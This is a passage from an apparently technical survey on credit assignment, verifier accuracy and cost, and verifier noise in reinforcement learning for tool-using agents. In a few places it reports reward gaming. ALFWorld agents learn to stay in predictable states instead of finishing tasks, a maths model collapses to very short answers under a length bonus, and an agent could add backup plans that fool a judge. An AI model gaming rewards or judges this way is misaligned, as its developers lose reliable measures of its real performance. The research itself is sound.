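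In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) got a different result with longer conversations. They trained an agent to handle several user requests in a row, each of which may need several tool calls. An *exchange* here, which the paper calls a turn, means everything from the user's message to the agent's reply. The steps in an exchange are the user's message, each agent action (reasoning plus a tool call or a reply) and each tool response.

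GPT-5 used a reference conversation to write a checklist of yes-or-no items for each exchange. In one conversation, a van costs more than the user's $500 target, and one item is whether the agent suggested cheaper options. Items have weights, and some have prerequisites. At every step, a smaller model checks which items the agent has satisfied. It also simulates a tool's response when the reference conversation doesn't include one for the same call.

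Zhang and colleagues used these verdicts to compute advantages in three ways:

- *Trajectory level* averages the checklist scores over all exchanges and gives every token the same advantage.
- *Exchange level* compares the score for each exchange with the scores for the same exchange in other attempts.
- *Step level* compares attempts item by item and gives each step its own advantage.

The step-level version has to deal with delayed results. If the Wuhan request had an item for recommending a train that arrives on time, the agent would satisfy it only in its answer, although the train search made this possible. Zhang and colleagues therefore *backfill* the credit. Once the agent satisfies an item, they also credit every earlier step at which the item's prerequisites were already met. They subtract the share of attempts that satisfied the item, so if two of eight did, each credited step gets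 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 before normalisation. Backfilling would reward the train search, but also any irrelevant search made before the answer.

Early in training, the step-level agent improved fastest, followed by the exchange-level agent. Both later collapsed, the step-level agent sooner and more severely, while the trajectory-level agent kept improving and performed best in the end. Zhang and colleagues show this only as training curves and don't report the size of the gap.

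The final agent was trained with trajectory-level assignment and scored 26.8% on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, compared with 18.4% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The gain shows that the checklist reward worked, but it does not establish that trajectory-level assignment was better.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to noise. The judge and the simulated tools both make mistakes, and averaging over the whole conversation partly cancels them out. At step level, the errors enter the update more often, and normalisation can amplify them. They expect finer credit assignment to work better with a more reliable judge.

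Another reason may lie in the formulas, since MT-GRPO and TRM's version both include the final outcome in every turn's advantage, whereas the exchange-level version uses only that exchange's score. An agent trained with the exchange-level version could therefore learn to do well in one exchange at the expense of the next. This resembles what happened when Wei and colleagues split runs into separate examples.

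### Credit from how predictable the answer becomes

If a question has a known answer, a method can measure progress towards it without asking a judge about each turn. After each turn, *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the transcript so far to a frozen copy of the untrained agent and calculates the probability this copy assigns to the correct answer. A useful search should raise this probability.

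Let $\bar{\ell}_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ turns. It is 0 if the answer is certain and negative otherwise, so the remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar{\ell}_k + 0.1$, where the 0.1 keeps the gap above zero. The credit for the next turn is

$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

This measures the gap's relative change. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 halves it, whereas reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 hardly matters.

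Suppose an agent takes three turns on a question with an initial gap of 4:

1. It searches and gets a list of links. The gap stays at 4, so the credit is 0.
2. It opens a page containing the key fact. The gap falls to 2, and the credit is log 2 ≈ 0.69.
3. It opens an irrelevant page. The gap rises to 2.5, and the credit is about −0.22.

The credits add up to 0.47, which is log(4/2.5), so the total depends only on the first and last gaps. An agent can't increase the total by adding useless searches.

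But the first search gets no credit, even though it produced the link to the right page. Tao and colleagues therefore average each turn's credit with that of the next two turns, weighted by 0.8 and 0.64. The first search then gets (0 + 0.8 × 0.69 − 0.64 × 0.22)/2.44 ≈ 0.17. After averaging, the two end points no longer exactly determine the total. Tao and colleagues multiply the turn credit by 0.2 and add it to the ordinary outcome advantage. Turns close to the end also get some extra credit or blame for the outcome.

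They tested TRACE on difficult research questions, allowing up to 60 tool-using turns in training. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks.

| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| TRACE | 34.0 | 38.1 |

These gains of 4.5 and 5.6 points are larger than TRM's, perhaps because the runs are longer and a single reward is less informative. They also depend on the settings. On one benchmark, the smaller agent scored 35.6 with the best look-ahead but 28.9 with the longest one tested, below the 30.0 for ordinary GRPO. Each of these ablations used a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

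TRACE needs a short, known answer, so it wouldn't suit the Wuhan itinerary. Predictability is also only a proxy for evidence, because a page that mentions the correct name in an unrelated context might make the answer more predictable without supporting it.

### Credit from scores already observed

For some tasks, a verifier already scores the agent's work after every turn, for example by running the tests on each draft of a program. Liao, Chen and Tang (2026) point out in *TCPO* that such a score measures the quality of the current draft, not what the latest turn contributed. A turn gets a perfect score if it leaves a correct program unchanged, but may get a low one even if it prepares a later repair.

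TCPO (Turn-Level Credit Policy Optimization) first compares each turn's score with the best earlier score in the run and gives the turn credit for exceeding it. Once the agent has solved the task, TCPO gives a turn a small credit for keeping the solution intact and a penalty for breaking it.

The remaining turns come before the first success and don't improve on the best score so far. For these, TCPO takes the best score the agent reached later and subtracts the average for other attempts that were also stuck at that turn.

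The example shows five drafts of a program. It assumes all weights are 1, and that the comparable attempts later reached an average best score of 0.7 after draft 2 and 0.8 after draft 3.

| Draft | Share of tests passed | Change from previous draft | TCPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

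Draft 2 gets credit despite being worse than draft 1, because the run ended up succeeding more fully than comparable runs. That may be too much credit if draft 4 succeeded by undoing draft 2's changes.

TCPO checks some of these cases directly. It chooses the stuck turns where the agent's output was least probable under its own model, restores the situation before each one, and samples eight alternatives. The turn's credit becomes the original output's score minus the average score of the alternatives. If all of them score the same, TCPO keeps the earlier estimate.

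Liao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model using different ways of assigning credit. A problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts is correct at any turn.

| Credit used in training | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole run | 56.6% | 27.9% |
| Verifier's score for each turn | 59.0% | 30.3% |
| Change from the previous score | 59.8% | 30.4% |
| Comparison with the best earlier score | 62.2% | 31.5% |
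| With later scores added | 63.4% | 31.7% |
| Full TCPO, with sampled alternatives | 65.2% | 32.2% |

On mathematics, scoring each turn separately accounts for 2.4 of the 8.6 points gained, and converting the scores into credit accounts for the other 6.2. On programming, the two parts contribute about equally. The full method took only 3–5% more training time than the version without sampled alternatives. Sampling at randomly chosen turns gave almost no benefit, so choosing the uncertain turns seems to matter.

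The evidence for tool-using agents is more limited. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, agents trained with TCPO completed 74.4% of tasks on one test set and 49.9% on a harder one. Agents trained with GVPO, an earlier method that also uses intermediate verifier results, completed 72.6% and 49.4%. Liao and colleagues didn't include agents trained with one reward for the whole run in this comparison. Sampling alternatives also requires restoring the environment to its earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible after a real booking.

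### What a log can't reveal about a turn

Restoring the environment also has a theoretical justification. In a separate survey of credit assignment, not part of *CM2*, Zhang defines a turn's causal contribution as the average reward after the chosen action minus the average reward after an alternative action taken from the same situation. Text logs alone may not be enough to determine even whether this difference is positive or negative.

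The proof uses a hidden state that affects both the action and the result. Suppose an agent can search for trains in database A or database B, and a status message that is missing from the log names the one to use. The message names each database half the time, the agent always follows it, and every run succeeds. In the log, both databases therefore appear to work every time. The table describes two worlds that would both produce this log.

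| Hidden message | Agent uses | Result | Other database, world 1 | Other database, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use A" | A | Success | B would fail | B would work |
| "Use B" | B | Success | A would work | A would fail |

In world 1, A would work every time and B half the time, so choosing A rather than B adds 0.5 to the expected reward. In world 2, B would work every time and A half the time, so choosing A subtracts 0.5. We can't tell which world is real by collecting more logs of the same kind or by having a better judge read them.

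Zhang also proves that if a researcher restores the same state, tries both actions, and continues in the same way after each, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the contribution. Giving a model the same text again may not restore that state, because the website or database may have changed.

By this standard, TRM's scores, CM2's checklist verdicts and TRACE's probabilities are proxies for a turn's contribution. TCPO comes closer by sampling alternatives, but it scores only the next output and doesn't continue each alternative to the end. The proof covers only the worst case and doesn't estimate how often proxies get the sign wrong. The gains from TRM and TRACE suggest that proxies can be useful, at least when a final-answer check remains part of the reward.

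### Partial rewards when every attempt fails

If every attempt fails but some earn partial rewards, GRPO reinforces the least bad attempts, and can reinforce them as strongly as a success. The same happens with the weighted sums in the previous section.

Suppose four attempts all fail, but one earns 0.3 for good intermediate work and the others earn 0.1. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation about 0.087, so the advantages are +1.73 for the first attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. A successful attempt would get the same +1.73 in a group where the other three failed.

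Reducing the partial rewards doesn't help. Rewards of 0.003 and 0.001 give the same advantages, as Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proves. If all the attempts fail and the only difference between them is a partial score $s_i$ with weight $\lambda$, then

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean score and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviation. The weight cancels out.

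Wang trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and gave them a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. Success was worth 10 points, while the prediction reward could change a run's total by at most 0.1. The agents still learned to stay in predictable situations, and they made nearly perfect predictions but completed almost no tasks. Reducing the prediction reward's weight to a tenth of its original value didn't prevent this, but removing the division by the standard deviation did.

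Discarding unanimous groups works only if the filter uses the right metric. In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, Yu (2026) trained a model on grade-school mathematics, giving 1 point for a correct answer and subtracting up to 0.3 for length. Among wrong answers, the shortest therefore scored best. The model started at about 71.5% accuracy. The table shows its accuracy after 40 training steps, with the last column based on single runs.

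| Groups discarded | Dividing by the standard deviation | Without dividing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| Those with equal total rewards | 4.0% | 74.7% |
| Those with equal outcomes | 75.4% | 73.8% |

In the two collapsed versions, responses shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens. The filter on total rewards missed most of the all-failed groups because responses within a group differed in length, and therefore in total reward. Ning and colleagues' filter avoids this problem because their travel reward is always 0 or 1, but it would stop working as intended if they gave partial credit. Yu's model did not collapse, however, when the partial reward favoured longer wrong answers, or correctly formatted ones.

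Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EchoMERIT*, encountered the problem with an agent that interprets heart ultrasound scans. Their reward subtracts points for tool errors and retries, and they don't divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is still enough to give the least-penalised wrong run a positive advantage. Their fix has three parts:

- A wrong run can score at most 0.15, and a correct one scores at least 0.80.
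- If every run in a group is wrong, all the advantages are 0.
- In mixed groups, a wrong run's advantage can be negative or zero, but never positive.

This fix guarantees that training never reinforces a wrong run as a whole, but it barely affected the agent's accuracy, which stayed between 70.3% and 70.4% on the main test set with or without it. Liang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly made the agent more disciplined in its use of tools.

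The fix also discards information that turn-level credit could use. If all eight attempts at a difficult Wuhan request fail, some may still contain a good train search. TRM's version can reward that search without letting it dominate the update, because it applies the 0.01 weight after normalisation, so the weight can't cancel out. TRACE doesn't normalise turn credit across the group, so it doesn't magnify tiny differences in progress.

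## Precision and cost of each arrangement

Adding turn-level checks to a trajectory-level check removes more bad runs, but also rejects more good ones and usually takes more judge calls. The size of each effect depends on the number of turns, the judge's error rates and the mix of runs the agent produces.

### How errors accumulate over turns

Suppose a turn check passes a consistent turn with probability $s$ and an inconsistent one with probability $b$. Suppose also that its errors are independent, so a mistake on one turn doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. If every turn has to pass, then for a run of $T$ turns

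$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{all consistent}) = s^T, \qquad P(\text{pass} \mid \text{one inconsistent}) = s^{T-1}\,b$$

A judge that passes 97% of consistent turns passes only 0.97⁷ ≈ 81% of good 7-turn runs. The pass rate for good runs falls to 54% over 20 turns and 14% over 64 turns, the average length for one software-engineering set-up in Zhang's survey. To pass 90% of good runs, the judge would need to pass about 98.5% of consistent turns in a 7-turn run and 99.8% in a 64-turn run.

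Longer runs don't lower precision in this model. An extra consistent turn multiplies the pass rates of good and bad runs by the same $s$, so the ratio between them stays at $b/s$. The developer does lose more good runs. In practice, a longer run also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake.

The developer could allow one failed check per run. With 7 turns and $b = 0.20$, 98% of good runs would then pass, up from 81%. But 86% of runs with one inconsistent detail would also pass, up from 17%, because the allowed failure is usually the one caused by that detail.

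Errors accumulate in the same way in *OpenComputer*, which compares verifiers with human labels on 120 desktop tasks, each with a checklist. A model judge agreed with people on 92.2% of checklist items but on only 95 tasks (79%). Hard-coded verifiers agreed on 97.3% of items and 113 tasks (94%), so their lead over the model judge was about 5 percentage points on items and 15 on tasks.

### An invented example with seven turns

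All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent produces 1,000 travel plans, each after seven tool-using turns:

- 400 are good.
- 300 are infeasible but agree with every tool response.
- 300 are feasible but have one detail that contradicts a tool response, such as a wrong departure time.

The trajectory check passes 95% of feasible plans and 10% of infeasible ones. Each turn check passes 97% of consistent turns and 20% of inconsistent ones, and all errors are independent.

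| Checks | Good plans accepted | Infeasible plans accepted | Inconsistent plans accepted | Precision | Recall | Judge calls per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 380 | 30 | 285 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Turns only | 323 | 242 | 50 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 7 |
| Both | 307 | 24 | 47 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.9 |

Together, the two checks accept 400 × 0.95 × 0.97⁷ ≈ 307 good plans. Either check alone improves only modestly on the 0.40 precision of accepting every plan, because each accepts most of the bad plans that the other would catch. This fits Ning and colleagues' ablation, in which the agent trained with both checks did best.

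The benefit of adding turn checks depends on the agent making both kinds of mistake. If all 600 bad plans were infeasible, the trajectory check alone would have a precision of 0.86. Adding turn checks would not change that, because they pass good and infeasible plans at the same rate, but it would still lower recall to 0.77.

### What the gate costs

If the trajectory check passes a share $a$ of all plans, the two-stage gate's expected number of calls per plan is

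$$1 + aT$$

With $a$ = 0.695, the gate takes 1 + 0.695 × 7 ≈ 5.9 calls per attempt. A GRPO group of eight attempts therefore takes about 47 calls, compared with 8 for the trajectory check alone and 56 for the turn checks alone.

Because the reward is a product, running the turn checks first wouldn't change any verdict, but it would take 7 + 0.616 ≈ 7.6 calls, since 61.6% of plans pass all seven turn checks and go on to the trajectory check. If the two stages cost $c_F$ and $c_C$ and pass shares $p_F$ and $p_C$ of all plans, checking feasibility first is cheaper when

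$$\frac{c_F}{1-p_F} < \frac{c_C}{1-p_C}$$

Each side is the compute needed to reject one plan, which in the example is about 3.3 calls for the trajectory check and 18.2 for the turn checks. The trajectory check should go last only if it takes more compute than about 5.6 turn calls, which could happen if its judge reads hundreds of screenshots or operates the computer.

The saving shrinks as the agent improves, because more plans reach the second stage. In the table, only the agent changes and the judges stay the same.

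| Agent | Good | Infeasible | One inconsistent detail | Gate's precision | Calls per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.44 | 4.1 |
| As above | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.81 | 5.9 |
| Stronger | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.96 | 7.4 |

Always running both checks takes 8 calls, so the gate saves almost half of them for the weaker agent and less than a tenth for the stronger one. The saving is largest when the accepted plans are least reliable. Once more than about 89% of plans are feasible, the gate uses more calls than the seven turn checks alone. At the deployed DiDi agent's rate of 87.6%, the gate would use 6.9 calls.

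Stopping at the first failed turn would reduce the number of judge calls in the original example from 5.9 to about 4.9, if the inconsistent detail is equally likely to be on any turn. The overall verdict stays the same, but the judge has to check the turns one after another instead of all at once, so training may take longer. The developer also loses the verdicts on later turns, which a per-turn reward would need.

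The number of calls doesn't measure how much the judge reads in each one. Suppose the request, plan and rubric take up 2,000 tokens and each tool response takes up 1,000.

| Way of checking seven turns | Tokens read |
|---|---|
| Seven calls, each with one tool response | 21,000 |
| One call with all seven tool responses | 9,000 |
| Seven calls, each with all tool responses so far | 42,000 |

The last figure grows with the square of the number of turns, so it would soon make up most of the cost of a long run. Putting everything in one call (batching) avoids rereading the shared text. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of computer-using agents, the judge labels every step of a run in a single request, although some runs have hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. Batching gives the judge a longer and more complicated question, which may make its labels less accurate.

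### How accurate judges are on turns and whole runs

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models judge single actions. Its 984 test cases come from four existing tool-use benchmarks. Each case contains the history of a run, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. The model has to pick the correct action, so guessing would score 50%.

| Verifier | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
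|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

The small trained model has the highest average, but its lead comes entirely from BFCL. The model's training data included other cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox. On the remaining three benchmarks, the model averages 76.0% and Claude Haiku averages 84.8%.

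The large models did worse than guessing on BFCL, perhaps because some cases depend on unusual rules for a tool. In one, the user wants to copy files into another folder. The wrong action passes file paths to the copy tool, which looks reasonable, but this tool only accepts names in the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. The low scores are still surprising, because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku were two of the three models that had checked the labels.

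The training method also affected the scores. On GTA and ToolTalk, which weren't in the training data, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 64.9%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 51.6%, or 56.0% when the model also learned to write out its reasoning, while GRPO raised it to 79.0%. When Li and colleagues used the verifiers to choose among eight candidates, verifiers that had scored below 50% often made the agent worse.

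The estimated cost per call, based on API prices, was much lower for the small trained model than for the commercial ones. This difference matters more for turn checks, which a gate may call seven times per run, than for a single trajectory check.

Judging a whole run seems to be harder. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of runs, with each pair on the same task. The worse run may, for example, ignore a changed requirement or invent a tool result. Models that compared two runs judged every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

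Qwen-Plus had the highest average score, 70.0%, but no model was best in every category. GPT-5 led on refusing unsafe requests, with 84.8% compared to 55.9% for Qwen-Plus. On the hardest multi-turn plans, GPT-5 scored 45.8% and Qwen-Plus scored 68.8%.

Accuracy also fell as the pairs of runs got longer. It was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens, but above 32,000 several judges did worse than guessing. The longest single run had about 29,600 tokens, so only pairs of unusually long runs could exceed 32,000, and there may be too few for a precise estimate. The decline is still a reason to be cautious about batching.

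Both benchmarks measure *selection error*, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two pieces of work. We can relate this roughly to the pass rates in the invented example. If a verifier judges each piece separately and breaks ties with a coin toss, it picks the better one with probability

$$\frac{1 + (\text{pass rate for good work}) - (\text{pass rate for bad work})}{2}$$

The example's turn check would score 88.5% and its trajectory check 92.5%, well above the best measured averages of 78.6% and 70.0%. If the checks matched those averages but still passed good work at the same rates, they would pass 40% of inconsistent turns and 55% of infeasible plans, and the gate's precision would fall from 0.81 to 0.57.

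That is probably too pessimistic for most training runs, because the benchmarks deliberately use wrong answers that look plausible, while many failures in training are obvious. The checks can also be much more accurate when code performs most of them, as the ARE verifier's precision of 0.99 suggests.

### Judges that can use tools

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested tool-using judges similar to VAGEN on 516 runs from web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office runs, they replayed each run to restore its final state and let the judge inspect that state.

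The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall into one score. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so a stronger model without tools can match a weaker model with them.

F1 doesn't show which kind of error changed, so the table gives the error rates without tools and then with them. For web search, Shi and colleagues judged the individual items in each answer instead of the whole run.

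| Judge and task | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, spreadsheets | 37% → 9% | 35% → 25% |
| GPT-5 mini, files | 42% → 38% | 34% → 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, files | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, in-depth web search | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |

With tools, the judges rejected good work less often in all four cases, but they didn't reliably accept bad work less often. In the search tasks, DeepSeek accepted more bad items with tools, perhaps because it approved an item more readily once it found any supporting page. *trajectory-judge* (2026) also measures both kinds of error by matching faulty runs with clean ones, since a judge that flags many runs can seem good at finding faults unless the test also counts false alarms.

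The judges' errors rarely came from failing to use their tools. On file tasks, about 56% of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading what a tool returned and 37% from reasoning badly about correct evidence. In one case, the agent never renamed a file to `answer.html` as required. The judge confirmed that the file didn't exist and wrote that the agent hadn't created it, but the recorded verdict was a pass.

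F1 rose when the judge could take more steps, with the largest gains at small limits. More reasoning effort did not always help, as GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 with medium effort and 73.8 with high. Shi and colleagues describe agentic judging as substantially more expensive, so they tested four additional judges on only three of the seven task types. They don't give its cost.

### Correlated errors and repeated judging

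The formulas assume that errors are independent from turn to turn, but a judge that misreads an itinerary may make the same mistake on every turn. Shared errors can let more good runs pass. If the judge in the example kept its 3% error rate but erred on either all seven turns of a plan or none, 97% of good plans would pass the turn checks instead of 81%.

Correlated errors do more harm when the developer repeats a check to make it more reliable. Suppose three judges vote on every turn in the example. If their errors are independent, the majority passes 99.7% of consistent turns and 10.4% of inconsistent ones, which raises the gate's precision from 0.81 to 0.86 and its recall from 0.77 to 0.93. If all three judges always make the same errors, precision and recall don't change. The number of calls rises to 15.6 in both cases.

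Real judges can be closer to the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the models provided about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference. The task didn't involve agents, so the figure may differ for tool-using runs.

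*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when one model judges the same agent runs repeatedly. Its method also gets more information from each call. A standard judge gives a single score, while this method averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the result is 4.4 instead of 4.

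In one comparison, two agents had to speed up a database query without changing its output. One agent checked its query against the original on the real database, while the other used an altered copy and failed the task's hidden test. Over 100 repetitions, a standard judge scoring from 1 to 5 gave the two runs the same score 88 times. With ties broken at random, it would have ranked the successful run higher about 56 times. Averaging over a 20-level scale removed the ties and ranked the successful run higher 77 times.

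On a larger set of runs from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the averaging method with Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the better run of each pair 74.7% of the time with one pass and 77.5% with 16. If the passes erred independently, a majority vote of 15 would be right about 98% of the time. The small gain suggests that the passes mostly fail on the same difficult pairs. Kwok and colleagues explain that averaging reduces random variation but not the judge's bias.

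Making better use of one pass can improve accuracy more than averaging many. Averaging 16 standard scores from GPT-5.5 gave 79.1% accuracy. Sending a single GPT-5.5 analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash and using Gemini's score probabilities gave 80.1%, with two calls instead of 16.

Combining answers to different questions also improved accuracy. Kwok and colleagues asked separately whether a run met the task's requirements, produced the right output format and had no errors in its logs. Each question alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4% accuracy, and combining them gave 78.3%.

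Comparing every pair of runs takes many comparisons, because 20 candidates form 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues reduced the number by first comparing each candidate with two others and then comparing all of them with one or more leading candidates. Across 89 tasks, choosing at random gave 52.6% accuracy, and comparing every pair gave 67.4% with 13,111 comparisons. Their method, using one leading candidate, reached 65.8% with 2,570 comparisons. These tests covered choosing among finished runs, and the reinforcement learning tests in the same paper didn't include multi-turn tool use.

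### Stopping a run early

Stopping a failing run early saves both the agent's and the judge's tokens, but it limits which checks a developer can use. While the agent is still working, a judge can assess whether a call was valid or useful, but it can't yet compare the final itinerary with a tool response.

Errors also accumulate here. If a verifier has a 3% chance of wrongly stopping a good run after each of seven turns, it will stop 19% of good runs. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, control this error over the whole run. Their method works with any verifier that gives a score after each step:

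1. They collect finished runs with known results and the verifier's score after every step.
2. They train a simple classifier for each step to estimate the probability of success from the scores so far.
3. They convert that probability into a ratio that measures the evidence of failure.
4. They find the highest ratio that each successful run reached and set a threshold that few successful runs would exceed.

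If $g_t$ is the estimated probability of success after step $t$ and $\pi$ is the overall success rate, the ratio is

$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose 60% of runs succeed, but a particular run has an estimated 20% chance of success given its scores after three turns. Then $M_3$ = (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6, so these scores are six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. The method stops the run if this ratio ever exceeds the threshold.

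Using each run's highest ratio accounts for every chance to stop it by mistake. The developer chooses a maximum share $\alpha$ of good runs to stop and an allowed probability $\delta$ that the threshold will stop more than this share. The method needs at least $\log\delta / \log(1-\alpha)$ successful calibration runs, which is 49 for $\alpha = 0.09$ and $\delta = 0.01$. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred calibration runs worked well in practice.

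Tests of the method used two tool-calling agents and a reasoning model. On HotpotQA, with an overall limit of 40% on wrongly stopped runs, the method stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores with a 0.4 cut-off stopped 84% of failing runs but 60% of successful ones. Applying the calibrated threshold to the raw scores, without the ratio, stopped 36% of failing runs and 12% of successful ones.

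The token savings were less impressive. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one setting used 84% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, or 86% of the original. That is only slightly better than skipping a random 16% of the problems, which would have kept about 84% of the accuracy. The best result on any dataset kept up to 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens. On MATH, the other approaches needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach comparable accuracy.

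The guarantee applies only to runs similar to those in the calibration set. The agent's behaviour keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so a threshold based on an early version could stop too many good runs from a later one. The developer would need to collect new finished runs regularly, including some that the method would have stopped, which would offset part of the computation saved by stopping runs early.

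## What verifier errors do to learning

During training, the agent learns from the verifier's verdicts, so a wrong verdict affects later runs as well as the run it judged. The amount of harm depends on the cause of the error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between random and systematic errors.

The chance of a *random* error depends only on whether the work is good or bad. For example, a judge might pass one in ten itineraries that get the traveller there too late, whatever else the agent writes. A *systematic* error depends on something in the request or in the agent's work. If a judge passes any itinerary with a backup plan, even when the traveller would arrive too late, the agent can learn to add one.

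### Random errors and the J criterion

Random errors have a simple theory, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) set out in *Rate or Fate?* Let $t$ be the true-accept rate, which is another name for recall, and $f$ the false-accept rate, the share of bad attempts that the verifier accepts. Then

$$J = t - f$$

A verifier that accepts 90% of good itineraries and 10% of bad ones has a $J$ of 0.8. One that accepts 95% of all itineraries, good or bad, has a $J$ of 0. If 80% of the itineraries are good, the second verifier's verdicts are right 77% of the time, but they don't help the agent tell good itineraries from bad ones.

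The effect on GRPO follows in three steps. Suppose a share $p$ of the agent's attempts at a task are good.

1. The verifier accepts a share $q = f + Jp$ of all attempts.
2. Good attempts get an average reward of $t$ and bad ones $f$. After GRPO's normalisation, the average advantage of good attempts therefore exceeds that of bad ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$ is the standard deviation of the rewards.
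3. The update can shift probability from bad attempts to good ones only if the agent produces both, and it moves slowly when $p$ is near 0 or 1. This adds a factor of $[p(1-p)]^2$.

With a learning rate $\eta$, the success rate therefore changes at

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, [p(1-p)]^2$$

where the $t$ in $dp/dt$ is training time. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is positive, the agent improves, and with enough training it ends up as good as one with a perfect verifier. If $J$ is 0, it doesn't improve or get worse on average. If $J$ is negative, it learns to fail.

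To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. They trained for 1,410 updates with eight attempts per problem and ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| $J$ | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
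| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning goes in the direction the theory predicts in every row, but not at the predicted speed. According to the equation, a $J$ of −0.1 should lower accuracy more slowly than a $J$ of 0.3 raises it, yet the model trained at −0.1 lost almost all its ability. This may be partly because a failing model writes longer responses, which the training software cuts off and scores as 0. Those scores would add false rejects and lower $J$ further.

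The experiment was also too short to show that noisy training eventually catches up. Many developers add a *KL penalty*, which discourages the agent from moving far from the original model. With this penalty, the same theory predicts that training settles at an intermediate accuracy that depends on $J$, so noise lowers final accuracy as well as learning speed.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) makes the stronger claim that GRPO's normalisation exactly cancels the average effect of symmetric flips. This seems wrong, because GRPO computes the standard deviation $\sigma$ from the verdicts after the flips. For a task the agent solves half the time, flipping 10% of verdicts leaves $\sigma$ at 0.5 and lowers $J$ from 1 to 0.8, so the advantage gap falls from 2 to 1.6. This weakens the learning signal by 20%, although the agent's accuracy may fall by much less.

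### How much random noise training tolerates

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye also corrupted unit-test results. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, with three tests and 16 attempts per problem. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for a whole group of attempts, and drew new errors each time a problem came up. The table shows the best average score on 90 validation problems, over three to six runs per setting. The score is roughly the share of tests passed.

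| Groups inverted | $J$ | Best validation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 90.0% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 89.4% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 89.6% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 88.0% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 81.7% |
| 50% | 0 | 59.9% |

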